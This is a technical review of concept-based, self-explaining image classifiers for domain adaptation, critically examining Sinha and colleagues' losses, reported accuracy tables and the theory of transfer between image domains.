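Learning concepts by reconstructing images may not work well for photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, argue that a few concept scores can reconstruct a digit, whose strokes have predictable positions, but not a natural image, whose contents can be anywhere. They trained their concept-based classifier once with a reconstruction loss and once with a contrastive loss, which compares images with one another. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy was 69.3% with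 reconstruction and 74.0% with the contrastive loss. On handwritten digits, reconstruction was slightly more accurate, at 98.3% against 98.0%. Sinha and colleagues use both losses together.

### Making concepts survive changes to an image

With the basic objective alone, Sinha and colleagues expect concepts to absorb what they call domain noise, the incidental features of one style. Their first remedy is contrastive learning on altered copies of each image. They take the alterations from SimCLR, a standard recipe whose usual steps include cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring. If a concept score changes when a photograph of a chair loses its colour, the concept depended on colour, and the loss goes up:

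L_ssl = −log [ exp(s(e, e⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(e, e⁻)/τ) ]

Here e is the list of concept scores for the original image, e⁺ is the list for an altered copy of it, and each e⁻ is the list for an altered copy of another image. The function s measures similarity, and τ, set to 0.5, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The sum in this formula covers only the other images, while NT-Xent, the standard loss that the researchers name as their training objective, also includes the matching copy. Both versions decrease as an image's scores become more similar to those of its altered copy and less similar to those of other images.

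As an invented example of the standard version, suppose an image of a chair has a similarity of 0.8 to its recoloured copy, and similarities of 0.2 and 0 to two other images. The exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 1, so the loss is −log(4.95/7.44), or about 0.41. If the concepts depend on colour and the similarity to the recoloured copy is 0.4 instead, the loss rises to about 0.75. Training therefore shifts the concepts towards properties that recolouring doesn't change, such as the outline.

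This part of the training needs no class labels, but it can only teach the network to ignore the kinds of changes applied to the training images. Recolouring imitates part of the difference between a photograph and a drawing, but cropping and blurring can't turn realistic antlers into the two simple forks that a cartoonist draws.

Sinha and colleagues also describe the comparison images in conflicting ways. In their text, a comparison image can be any other image. Their illustration for a chair uses only images of things that aren't chairs, and their pseudocode applies the "negative" alterations to the original image itself. If any other image can be used, the loss will sometimes push two images of chairs apart, which works against the aim of giving each class consistent concepts. With ten equally common digits, about one in ten comparison images would belong to the same class as the original.

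### Pulling two domains towards one prototype

Altered photographs are still photographs, so the network could learn robust concepts for photographs and different ones for sketches. Sinha and colleagues call such a difference between domains concept shift. To reduce it, they compute a prototype for every class, which here means an average list of concept scores and not an example image. After each training step they update the prototype of class c:

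C_c ← μ × (average of F over the chosen source images) + (1 − μ) × (average of F over the chosen target images)

They choose five source images and one target image per class. The weight μ, between 0 and 1, decides how close the prototype stays to the source domain. A further loss then pulls the concept scores of each image towards the prototype:

L_grnd = L(F(x), C)

L is again the mean squared difference. C stands for all the prototypes, but the loss only makes sense if it compares each image with the prototype of its own class.

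Take the class "alarm clock" and two concepts that people would later describe as "round" and "glossy". Suppose the five photographs score 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 on "round", and 0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0 on "glossy". Their averages are 0.9 and 0.8. The one sketch scores 0.6 on "round" and 0.1 on "glossy". With μ = 0.8, the new prototype is

round: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84
glossy: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66

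Other values of μ move the prototype along the line between the two domains:

| μ | Prototype (round, glossy) | Loss for the sketch | Loss for an average photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84, 0.66 | 0.186 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.45 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 0.2 | 0.66, 0.24 | 0.012 | 0.186 |

A high μ moves mainly the sketches and barely moves the photographs, while a low μ does the reverse. Sinha and colleagues report most of their other settings but not the value of μ, so it is unclear which domain moved more in their experiments.

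The weight μ also determines how much influence a single picture has. At μ = 0.5, the one sketch counts as much as all five photographs together. If that sketch shows a square alarm clock, the whole class shifts towards "not round". All six images would have equal influence at μ = 5/6, or about 0.83.

Pulling the scores together helps with "round", since the sketched clock is round and should have scored higher. But the sketch has no gloss, so its score of 0.1 for "glossy" was right. At μ = 0.5 the loss still pushes this score up towards 0.45 and the photographs' score down towards the same value. The network can match the scores only by changing what the concept responds to, perhaps to some feature that clocks have in both domains. This may help classification, because a concept that disappears from sketches is of little use there, but the concept becomes consistent only because it no longer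 means gloss. The prototypes equalise how strongly each concept responds to a class, but they do not ensure that it keeps its meaning.

### Pulling together images of one class

Sinha and colleagues found that earlier self-explaining networks often used different concepts for different images of one class, even within a domain. They measure this with the concept fidelity score, the overlap between the concepts active in two images of the same class, and they add a term to increase it:

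L_fid = s(F(xᵢ), F(xⱼ)) for yᵢ = yⱼ

The condition yᵢ = yⱼ means the two images belong to the same class. The researchers define s as a similarity, but training minimises the total loss, so the formula taken literally would drive images of one class apart. Two alarm clocks with a similarity of 0.9 would be penalised more than two with a similarity of 0.2. The term works as intended only if s is a distance, such as one minus the similarity. Both the preprint and the conference version contain the same formula, so the mistake is probably in the notation, not the code.

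The term is meant for pairs of images from the same domain, although the pseudocode accepts any two images of the same class in the current batch. It overlaps with the prototype loss, which pulls all images of a class towards one point.

The three additions join the basic objective as follows:

total loss = L_CE + β(L_ssl + λ₁L_grnd + λ₂L_fid)

λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.1, and β is 0.5 for objects and 1 for digits. Sinha and colleagues warn that a high β makes the concepts brittle, while a very low β lets them overfit the source domain.

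All three additions act on the encoder F, not the relevance network H, and the total loss omits the original design's stability penalty. A concept may therefore score the same on a photographed clock and a sketched one but influence the classification of one much more than the other. Of the three meanings of "consistent" in the first section, the training directly promotes equal responses. It promotes equal influence only as far as the classification loss requires it.

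### What the method needs

The prototypes require class labels in both domains, because the network has to average sketches of alarm clocks with photographs of alarm clocks. Sinha and colleagues use many labelled source images and three labelled target images per class, which comes to 195 target images for the 65 classes of Office-Home and 378 for the 126 classes of the reduced DomainNet. They call the task "domain generalization" in their results tables, but it is domain adaptation because they train on target images.

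Nobody has to label or name the concepts. Each concept is a single number, and by default there are as many concepts as classes so that every class can have at least one of its own. Raising the number of concepts from 65 to 512 on Office-Home left accuracy on the target domain unchanged.

This default allows an uninformative solution in which each concept stands for one class, so the network's explanations only restate the class. Suppose concept 1 means "alarm clock", concept 2 means "bed", and so on through the list of classes. Every image then has one active concept, which satisfies the sparsity term. All images of a class have identical scores in both domains, so the prototype loss and the same-class term are zero, and classification is perfect. Only the reconstruction loss would clearly increase, since the decoder would redraw every alarm clock the same way.

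Sinha and colleagues illustrate each concept with the five training images from each domain that best represent it. In a network trained on art and moved to real-world images, one concept picked out round faces, including those of alarm clocks and rotary telephones, and another picked out the flat screens of televisions and monitors. In a network moved from 3D renders to photographs, a concept for wings picked out aeroplanes and some oddly shaped cars. These concepts cross class boundaries, as useful concepts should, but the name "wings" fits the cars only loosely, even though they are among the images chosen to illustrate the concept.

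### The methods used for comparison

Sinha and colleagues compared their network with an ordinary classifier trained on the same source and target labels, and with four concept-based methods. None of these methods was designed for a change of domain, so the researchers had to adapt them.

- SENN is the original self-explaining network, with a ResNet-34 in place of its small encoder and the slow stability penalty computed only at every tenth step.
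- DiSENN replaces SENN's autoencoder with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of scores.
- BotCL, the classifier of Wang and colleagues, finds the image region where each concept appears, reduces the concept to present or absent, and uses a contrastive loss to give images of the same class similar concepts.
- UnsupervisedCBM, from *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022), places discovered concepts beside the named ones of a concept bottleneck model.

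The last comparison method, UnsupervisedCBM, differs most from its original version. It requires named concepts such as wing colours, which these image collections lack, so Sinha and colleagues used the class labels, which the model also has to predict, as its named concepts.

*C-SENN* (2022) had already combined contrastive learning with self-explaining networks to make concepts easier to interpret in complex scenes. It used an object detector to direct the concepts towards things people can name. Sinha and colleagues added an attempt to align concepts between domains.

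### Local concepts for finding images across styles

A network can learn shared concepts through image retrieval, without any images from the target domain. In image retrieval, a user might submit a sketch of a sailboat, and the system ranks photographs by their similarity to it. Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning of Semantic Concepts for Open-set Cross-domain Retrieval*, built a system for queries whose class and style are both absent from training, so it cannot rely on one concept per class. They propose that a concept for a small part, such as a wheel, could help describe a motorbike even if the training images included only cars and bicycles.

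Each concept in their network is a vector vⱼ. The network divides an image into local regions, describes region i by a vector fᵢ, and shares the region out among the concepts according to distance:

aᵢⱼ = exp(−bⱼ‖fᵢ − vⱼ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−bⱼ‖fᵢ − vⱼ‖²)

The closer a region lies to a concept, the larger its share aᵢⱼ, and the learned number bⱼ controls how quickly the share falls with distance. The network multiplies each difference fᵢ − vⱼ by its share and adds the results into one vector for the whole image.

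Training uses sets of three images, for example a doodled flower, a photographed flower and a photographed dog. One loss pushes the doodled flower closer to the photographed flower than to the dog by a fixed margin. A second loss pushes both flowers to a distance from the dog that matches the distance between the words "flower" and "dog" in a language model's word vectors. The first loss is needed to bring the flowers together, because the second could be satisfied with them on opposite sides of the dog, each 5 units from it and 10 units from each other.

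Agarwal and colleagues trained on five DomainNet domains and tested with queries from the sixth. When the queries were sketches, 41.2% of the top 200 photographs retrieved showed the right class, compared with 24.3% for the best earlier method. The plain encoder scored 26.2%, and adding the concept vectors alone raised this to 36.5%. When the queries were quickdraw doodles, the full system scored only 15.8%.

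These results make it plausible that parts can serve as shared concepts, but the evidence concerns whole images. The researchers plotted the image vectors and found bicycles close to motorbikes and far from shoes, which they took as a sign of shared concepts such as wheels. The closeness could also come from shared handlebars, saddles and roads, or from the word vectors used in training, which may place the two names close together. To establish that a particular vector represents wheels in both photographs and sketches, researchers would have to check which regions it responds to in each.

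## Does training for shared concepts improve accuracy on the new domain?

In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, training for shared concepts raised accuracy on the target domain by about one point on average for pictures of objects. Most of the gain came on clipart, while accuracy on art and paintings usually fell. The results are from 2024 and use ResNet-34, an older network. Some of the published figures are odd enough to make such a small gain hard to trust.

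### The averages

The main baseline is S+T ("source and target"), an ordinary network without concepts. Yu and Lin (2023) describe S+T in *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Source Label Adaptation* as learning from the labelled source images and the few labelled target images with a standard classification loss, and call it the most naive strategy for the task. Sinha and colleagues included it to see how much accuracy a network loses by being explainable.

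The table shows accuracy on the target domain. The figures for Office-Home, DomainNet and digits are averages over all the transfers (pairs of source and target domains) that the researchers tested.

| Method | Office-Home, 12 transfers (%) | DomainNet, 7 transfers (%) | VisDA, photographs to renders (%) | VisDA, renders to photographs (%) | Digits, 6 transfers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S+T (no concepts) | 66.2 | 60.0 | 79.8 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
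| SENN | 65.6 | 58.3 | 79.6 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| DiSENN | 62.5 | 56.5 | 78.1 | 48.1 | 48.7 |
| BotCL | 64.9 | 58.4 | 80.2 | 49.8 | 31.7 |
| UnsupervisedCBM | 66.2 | 60.0 | 80.3 | 49.9 | 52.3 |
| Full method | 67.3 | 60.7 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 58.3 |

The full method gained 1.1 points over S+T on Office-Home and 0.7 points on DomainNet, while SENN, DiSENN and BotCL all lost accuracy on both collections. Across all four settings, the full method beat S+T and all four concept-based methods in 20 of 27 transfers.

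The gains on digits were larger, averaging six points. These tests used a small network with three convolutional layers. The handwritten digits came from MNIST and USPS, and the photographs of house numbers came from SVHN. Both methods did poorly on house numbers after training mostly on handwriting. Random guessing would score about 10%, and S+T scored 16% after training mostly on MNIST and 13% after training mostly on USPS. The full method scored 23% and 20%.

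Transfer in the opposite direction was much easier. With house numbers as the source, S+T scored 92% on MNIST and the full method scored 95%. House numbers vary in colour, typeface and background, so the training data already included more variety than MNIST contains. Tiwari and colleagues' networks also did better when moved from textured objects to plain ones than the reverse.

### Where accuracy rises and falls

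Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy of S+T on Office-Home, then that of the full method.

| Target | From art (%) | From clipart (%) | From product (%) | From real-world (%) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 54.0 / 58.7 | – | 53.8 / 55.4 | 55.7 / 60.2 | +3.6 |
| Art | – | 57.6 / 58.0 | 63.5 / 62.1 | 67.8 / 67.2 | −0.5 |
| Product | 73.1 / 73.7 | 72.3 / 71.9 | – | 80.8 / 81.3 | +0.2 |
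| Real-world | 74.2 / 75.0 | 68.3 / 68.9 | 73.1 / 74.8 | – | +1.0 |

The three transfers into clipart account for more than four fifths of the total gain. The average gain over the other nine is only about 0.2 points.

DomainNet shows a similar pattern:

| Transfer | S+T (%) | Full method (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting to clipart | 59.4 | 62.9 | +3.5 |
| Real to sketch | 50.1 | 52.1 | +2.0 |
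| Real to clipart | 60.0 | 61.2 | +1.2 |
| Painting to real | 73.9 | 74.2 | +0.3 |
| Clipart to sketch | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Sketch to painting | 59.5 | 59.1 | −0.4 |
| Real to painting | 62.2 | 60.5 | −1.7 |

Across the two collections, accuracy fell in five transfers, four of which had art or paintings as the target. Transfers to clipart gained the most. On Office-Home, this may be partly because clipart has the lowest starting accuracy and so the most room to improve. That explanation does not fit DomainNet, where painting to clipart and sketch to painting start within 0.1 points of each other, yet the first gained 3.5 points and the second lost 0.4.

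Yu and Lin report an example of how S+T fails on clipart. In the transfer from art, it assigned 38.5% of one class's clipart images to a single wrong class and only 19.8% to the right one. The confusion appeared early in training, and further training made it worse. Better concepts could separate two such classes, but we cannot tell from the averages whether the full method improved accuracy this way.

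Sinha and colleagues offer explanations for two of the cases where another method outperformed theirs, but neither explanation fits the rest of their results well.

UnsupervisedCBM did best on real-world to art in Office-Home and on sketch to painting in DomainNet. The researchers say this is because each pair combines a hand-drawn domain with a photographed one, and because the model has a discriminator, an extra network that helps make its concepts independent of the domain. However, the "P" in DomainNet stands for paintings, not photographs, so the first reason does not apply to sketch to painting. Where a drawn domain was paired with photographs, as in art to real-world and real to sketch, the full method did better. S+T also matched UnsupervisedCBM's score in both transfers without a discriminator.

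BotCL scored higher on clipart to art, with 58.2% against 58.0%. The proposed reason is that clipart contains little noise, so BotCL's simpler training is enough. But BotCL scored below S+T in the other three transfers from clipart, by 1.9 points on product images, 0.4 on real-world images and 1.2 on sketches. If the proposed reason were right, BotCL should have done well in those too.

Their explanation for DiSENN's low scores is more convincing. They blame the variational autoencoder, which is the main difference between DiSENN and SENN, and DiSENN scored about three points lower than SENN on Office-Home and two points lower on DomainNet.

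### What prototypes and contrastive learning each add

Sinha and colleagues tested three versions of their network to see which part of the training matters. The first had no additions for shared concepts. The second added class prototypes, which are the average concept scores that images of a class are pulled towards. The third used class prototypes and contrastive learning on altered images.

| Training | Office-Home (%) | DomainNet (%) | VisDA, to renders (%) | VisDA, to photographs (%) | Digits (%) |
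|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 66.1 | 58.3 | 79.6 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| With prototypes | 65.6 | 59.9 | 81.3 | 49.5 | 57.3 |
| With prototypes and contrastive learning | 67.3 | 60.7 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 58.3 |

Prototypes raised accuracy in 14 of 15 transfers across digits, VisDA and DomainNet. On Office-Home, they raised it in only four of twelve transfers and lowered it in seven, so the paper's claim that prototypes improve accuracy in almost all cases does not hold there. The worst case was product to art, where accuracy fell from 63.5% to 58.1%. Adding contrastive learning then raised accuracy in all 21 transfers between pictures of objects and in four of the six digit transfers.

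This might suggest that contrastive learning produces the accuracy gain on Office-Home and that the prototypes are unnecessary. The researchers left contrastive learning without prototypes out of their main comparison because they said it would defeat the purpose of keeping concepts consistent. However, their appendix does test it, since one of the weights they try for the prototype loss is zero. The appendix also lists the average distance between the concept scores of target images and the prototypes.

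| Weight of the prototype loss | Distance from prototypes, range over 12 transfers | Average accuracy on Office-Home (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 1.8 | 66.1 |
| 0.1 (the usual setting) | 0.18 to 0.32 | 67.4 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 64.6 |

Contrastive learning alone did no better than the basic network, and prototypes alone did slightly worse, so only the combination helped. This may be because the prototypes pull images of a class together while contrastive learning keeps different images apart, which would stop the concept scores from becoming too uniform.

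The last row, with a weight of 1, is the most relevant to shared concepts. The concept scores of target images lay almost exactly on the prototypes, so by this measure the two domains agreed almost perfectly, but accuracy was 1.6 points below that of S+T. Forcing agreement can evidently remove information that the classifier needs, as in the earlier alarm clock example, where the prototype loss pushed a sketch's concept scores towards "glossy" even though the sketch was not glossy.

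Experiments without concepts gave a similar result. *Surprisingly Simple Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Pretraining and Consistency* (2021) compared a method that aligns the features of two domains with one that mainly trains the network to give the same answer for an image and an altered copy. The second method's features made it easier to tell which domain an image came from, but they also classified clipart more accurately. Giving each clipart image the class of the most similar labelled one was 56.4% accurate with these features and 51.2% accurate with the aligned features.

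### How solid the S+T scores are

A gain of one point means little if S+T could have scored a point higher with slightly different training. All 19 S+T scores on Office-Home and DomainNet are identical to those in Yu and Lin's main results, and had already appeared in *Multi-level Consistency Learning for Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation* (2022). But elsewhere in their paper, Yu and Lin report higher S+T scores for two of these transfers, with the same network and the same three labelled target images per class.

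| Transfer | S+T, main results (%) | S+T, separate comparison (%) | Full method of Sinha and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art to clipart | 54.0 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Product to clipart | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.4 |

The largest gain on Office-Home shrinks from 4.7 points to 0.6 when compared with the higher scores, and the gain on the transfer from product images to clipart disappears. Changing just these two scores cuts the average gain on Office-Home from 1.1 points to 0.6.

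The problem is worse on VisDA. Sinha and colleagues report 49.4% for S+T when moving from renders to photographs, and 53.4% for their method. With ResNet-34 and three labelled photographs per class, *Surprisingly Simple Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Pretraining and Consistency* reports 59.9% for S+T, and *Multi-level Consistency Learning for Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation* reports 64.6%, averaged over classes. With one labelled photograph per class, the two papers report 57.7% and 60.2%. Differences in how the papers set up the test and measure accuracy may explain part of this gap. Still, a plain network in other papers has outperformed the full method on this transfer, so the four-point gain is weak evidence for shared concepts.

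Repeated experiments in this field often differ by more than the gains at issue. When Yu and Lin reran the method from *Multi-level Consistency Learning for Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation* on Office-Home, they got 75.3% instead of the published 77.1%. Sinha and colleagues say that bold type in their tables marks the best statistically significant result, but the tables list no standard deviations. An Office-Home domain has about 3,900 images on average, so an accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of test images alone. Seven of the twelve differences between S+T and the full method are no larger than that. (Testing both on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the choice of the three labelled images adds further variation.)

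### Identical scores

Several methods also have exactly the same scores as one another:

- UnsupervisedCBM matches S+T to the last digit in 25 of 27 transfers. In the other two, both on VisDA, it is exactly 0.5 points higher.
- SENN matches S+T in nine of the twelve Office-Home transfers, and the basic version of the new network matches S+T in eleven.
- The basic network matches SENN in every transfer on DomainNet, VisDA and digits.
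- The full method has the same accuracy with 65, 256 and 512 concepts in all twelve Office-Home transfers.

A tenth of a point on Office-Home is about four images. The accuracies of two networks with different parts and losses would normally differ by more than that, as would those of two training runs of the same network from different random starting points. Sinha and colleagues take the third kind of match as a sign that weak regularisation makes the two networks behave alike, and the last as a sign that a few concepts carry the relevant information. Either could make the scores similar, but neither is a reason to expect them to be exactly equal so often.

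The main results and the appendix also differ on the full method's accuracy for product to art, with 62.1% in the first and 63.5% in the second for what should be the same settings. The 62.1% figure is the largest loss on Office-Home, while 63.5% is a tie with S+T. BotCL's scores on digits are puzzling too. It reached 58% when moved from MNIST to USPS but only 17% in the opposite direction, where every other method scored at least 73%.

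Because of this, the comparisons between concept-based methods, and the ablation that depends on the basic network's scores, need an independent rerun before anyone relies on differences of a point or two. We still can't tell what happened in the experiments.

### The example images

Besides accuracy, Sinha and colleagues offer pictures as evidence that their concepts are shared. For example, alarm clocks and rotary telephones illustrate the concept for round faces in both art and real-world images. They show the five best examples from each domain for ten concepts, five from VisDA and five from Office-Home, and say they chose the concepts at random.

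A second set of pictures pairs each correctly classified target image with the training images for its most active concept. These show circular objects for an alarm clock and mostly flat objects for a bed. The appendix compares such pictures with the basic network's pictures, which the researchers judge barely relevant to the image being explained.

Telephones appear among the concept's best examples in both domains, which suggests that the concept responds to something telephones and alarm clocks share, plausibly roundness. If it stood only for the class "alarm clock", telephones would be unlikely to appear there.

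Five images per domain are too few to show how the concept behaves on the rest. Suppose 400 art images contain a round object and the concept responds strongly to only 40 of them. The top five images could all show round objects even though the concept misses 90% of the images with round objects. The concept could also respond strongly to many square objects with numbers on them, none of which reach the top five. Checking this would require labeling a random sample of images from each domain as round or not round and comparing the labels with the concept scores.

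The pictures also show little about how much each concept contributes to the predicted class. The researchers describe the illustrated concept both as the most active one and as the one with the highest relevance score. These are separate numbers in their network, so the most active concept may have little influence on the prediction. The researchers also chose only correctly classified images for the second set, so the pictures cannot show whether a concept that changed its meaning caused any of the errors.

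### Other uses of target images, and newer networks

Methods that also train on unlabelled target images gain far more accuracy than the full method did. With the same network and the same three labelled images per class, Yu and Lin's best results were 76.3% on Office-Home and 76.9% on DomainNet, compared with 67.3% and 60.7% for the shared concepts. The comparison is unequal because those methods train on many more target images, but it does show how much S+T's accuracy can be improved. On real to sketch, for instance, *Surprisingly Simple Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Pretraining and Consistency* raised S+T's 50.1% to 68.9% just by training the network to give consistent answers for altered copies of unlabelled sketches. Sinha and colleagues' contrastive loss needs no labels either, so in principle it could use such images.

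Newer networks start with higher accuracy. According to *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), CLIP averages 71.8% on Office-Home with a ResNet-50 and 82.4% with the larger ViT-B/16, without training on the collection. Later work on concepts has mostly tested different methods or different kinds of transfer. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares networks that discover their own concepts, including on a vision transformer, but its collections, such as CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, don't involve moving from photographs to drawings. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) does move concepts between domains, but it needs source images with concept labels. Zeng and colleagues built on CLIP and changed only the weights of its concepts.

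It is therefore unclear whether Sinha and colleagues' training would still help on a stronger network. Clipart would be the natural domain for testing this, because it remained the hardest target on Office-Home as networks got stronger. *PAS* (2026) lists average accuracies for three networks of increasing strength, which were about 55%, 61% and 68% on clipart, compared with 65%, 74% and 80% on art. But methods without concepts can also improve accuracy on clipart. *Vision-aware Multimodal Prompt Tuning for Uploadable Multi-source Few-shot Domain Adaptation* (2025) tuned CLIP's inputs with three labelled images per class, which raised accuracy from 67.7% to 73.6% on clipart and from 82.3% to 85.6% on average over all four domains. In a new test, training for shared concepts would need to beat this kind of tuning as well as S+T.

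## Does accuracy on the new domain show that the concepts are good?

High accuracy on a target domain shows that a network's scores still carry information about the class, but not that its concepts still respond to the same properties. A network can classify well with concepts that encode only the class.

### The case for using accuracy

Researchers rely on target accuracy partly because checking concepts directly requires images with concept labels, which are expensive. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) say in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that many developers do without these labels for this reason.

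In principle, accuracy on the new domain should also reflect the quality of the concepts, because a strict concept bottleneck model computes the class from the concept scores alone. If its scores on sketches were random, accuracy on the 65 classes of Office-Home would drop to chance, about 1.5%. A model that reaches 60% must therefore have concept scores that separate the classes on sketches too. Sinha and colleagues follow this reasoning when they judge the quality of learned concepts by how well those concepts generalize to new domains.

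The argument is weaker for Sinha and colleagues' own network, because its relevance network H also receives the image. Suppose the encoder F gave every concept a score of 1 on every image. The product F(x) ⊙ H(x) would then equal H(x), and the aggregator could classify from the relevance scores alone. They expect the sparsity term to prevent such degenerate solutions, but they give it very little weight.

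### A bound on the target error

The standard theory of moving classifiers between domains comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider problems with two classes and a fixed set of permitted classifiers, such as all linear ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted classifier h satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + 4√[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

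The terms have the following meanings:

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target images that h misclassifies.
- d is a measure of how different the two domains are for classifiers of this kind. Any two classifiers disagree on some share of the source images and some share of the target images. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between those shares that any pair can produce, and researchers can estimate it without class labels.
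- The square root allows for chance in drawing m unlabelled images from each domain. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the permitted classifiers are.
- λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single permitted classifier can reach.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that reaches λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target images on which the two disagree. That share exceeds the share of source images on which they disagree by at most ½d, and the source share is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

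With an invented source error of 5%, a ½d of 10 points, a sampling term of 2 points and a λ of 4 points, the target error can be at most 21%. The bound is much less useful with realistic numbers. For V = 100, 10,000 images per domain and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is about 178 points, so the bound exceeds 100%. Neural networks usually have a far larger V, so for them the bound shows what transfer depends on but can't be used to predict accuracy.

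None of the terms in the bound refers to concepts. Two networks that give the same answer on every image have the same errors in both domains, even if one relies on round outlines and the other on a texture nobody could name. The bound is also only an upper limit on target error, so the error can be low even when the divergence is large. A low target error is therefore no evidence that the domains match or that they share concepts.

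Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training with some target labels. The learner minimises a weighted sum of target and source error, αε_T + (1 − α)ε_S, which differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). This difference approaches zero as α approaches 1, however different the domains are. A network trained with target labels can therefore do well on sketches by learning from the labelled sketches, even if no concept carries over from photographs. Sinha and colleagues trained on three labelled target images per class, so some of their accuracy may have come from those images.

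### Why matching the two domains is not enough

Many methods of domain adaptation try to shrink the divergence by learning a representation that has the same distribution in both domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that a perfect match and zero source error can still go with a target error of 100%. Their example uses a single number x in place of an image:

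| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Members of class 1 | x above −½ | x below 1½ |
| Representation z | x + 1 | x − 1 |
| Range of z | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Members of class 1 | z above ½ | z below ½ |

The values of z are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both domains, so the two domains match perfectly. But any answer for a given z is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. Before the change of representation, a single rule (class 1 if x lies between −½ and 1½) classified everything correctly. Matching the domains therefore raised the bound's λ from 0 to 1.

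A concept called "dark" could behave like z. Photographed clocks might be dark and photographed apples light, while a sketcher shades the apples and leaves the clocks as outlines. The scores would have the same distribution in both domains, but a high score would indicate a clock in photographs and an apple in sketches. A developer without target labels would not notice. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the more general point that removing information can bring two domains closer while adding an error that nobody can observe.

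Matching also causes errors when the classes are not equally common in the two domains. Zhao and colleagues proved that

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)²

whenever d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Here d_Y is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the class frequencies of the two domains, and d_Z is the same quantity for the representations. Suppose apples make up 70% of the photographs and 10% of the sketches, and the rest are clocks. These are the shares from the earlier example about "red", for which the divergence was about 0.30 bits. If the representations match perfectly, d_Z is zero and the two error rates must add up to at least 15%. The reason is that a classifier with identically distributed inputs outputs "apple" equally often in both domains, which can't be right for both.

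The researchers saw a similar effect on the digit datasets MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which have different class frequencies. They used DANN, a method that trains features until a second network cannot predict which domain an image came from. In four transfers, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising.

The class prototypes of Sinha and colleagues guard against both problems because they use class labels from both domains. They pull sketched clocks towards photographed clocks rather than towards apples, and they don't require the classes to be equally common. But they don't ensure that a concept keeps its meaning, as the alarm clock example with "glossy" showed.

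### A network whose concepts are just the classes

The uninformative solution mentioned earlier, in which each concept stands for one class, makes the problem plain. A developer could build such a network from any ordinary classifier for Office-Home. Let each concept score 1 if the classifier chooses its class and 0 otherwise, set every relevance score to 1, and let both the aggregator A and the selection network T pass the concept scores through unchanged. The prediction is then

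ŷ = 0.8F(x) + 0.2F(x) = F(x)

The new network makes the same prediction as the ordinary classifier on every image in every domain, so it has the same target accuracy. Its explanation for classifying an image as an alarm clock is that the alarm clock concept is active. In this network, an alarm clock and a telephone with a round dial have no concept in common, and neither do a television and a monitor.

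Sinha and colleagues' default of one single-number concept per class provides just enough concepts for this solution. Adding more wouldn't rule it out, because the extra concepts can stay at zero. Using fewer would, but the concepts could still be arbitrary. For example, seven yes-or-no concepts can give 65 classes different codes, since 2⁷ = 128, and the codes could be the class numbers written in binary. One concept might then be active for beds, kettles and calculators only because their class numbers share a binary digit.

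The example images in the previous section suggest that the trained network is not this extreme case. We could not have inferred this from its accuracy, because S+T, which uses no concepts, scored almost as well.

### Right classes from wrong concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues showed that networks do learn such solutions in practice. In one task, a network sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd or even. The intended concepts are the digits' values, but training uses only the odd or even labels. The researchers then paired each learned concept with the true digit it fitted best and computed F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both misses and false alarms.

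| Network | F1 for the class | F1 for the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Concept bottleneck model without concept labels | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| DeepProbLog, which receives the correct rule | 0.99 | 0.43 |

A network can get the class right by knowing only whether each digit is odd or even, so it can merge 3, 5 and 7 into one concept without losing accuracy. When the task was to predict the sum itself, merging digits would have caused errors, and the same kind of concept bottleneck model scored 0.98 for the class and 0.99 for the concepts. So accuracy can be a good measure of concepts if a model can't get the classes right without learning the correct concepts.

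Few tasks constrain the concepts that strictly. Bortolotti and colleagues studied the odd-or-even task with only the digits 0 to 4. They counted 64 unintended solutions for a network that is given the correct rule, and about 100,000 for one that also has to learn the rule. Office-Home has no rule that connects "alarm clock" to roundness or to hands, so its class labels probably constrain the concepts even less.

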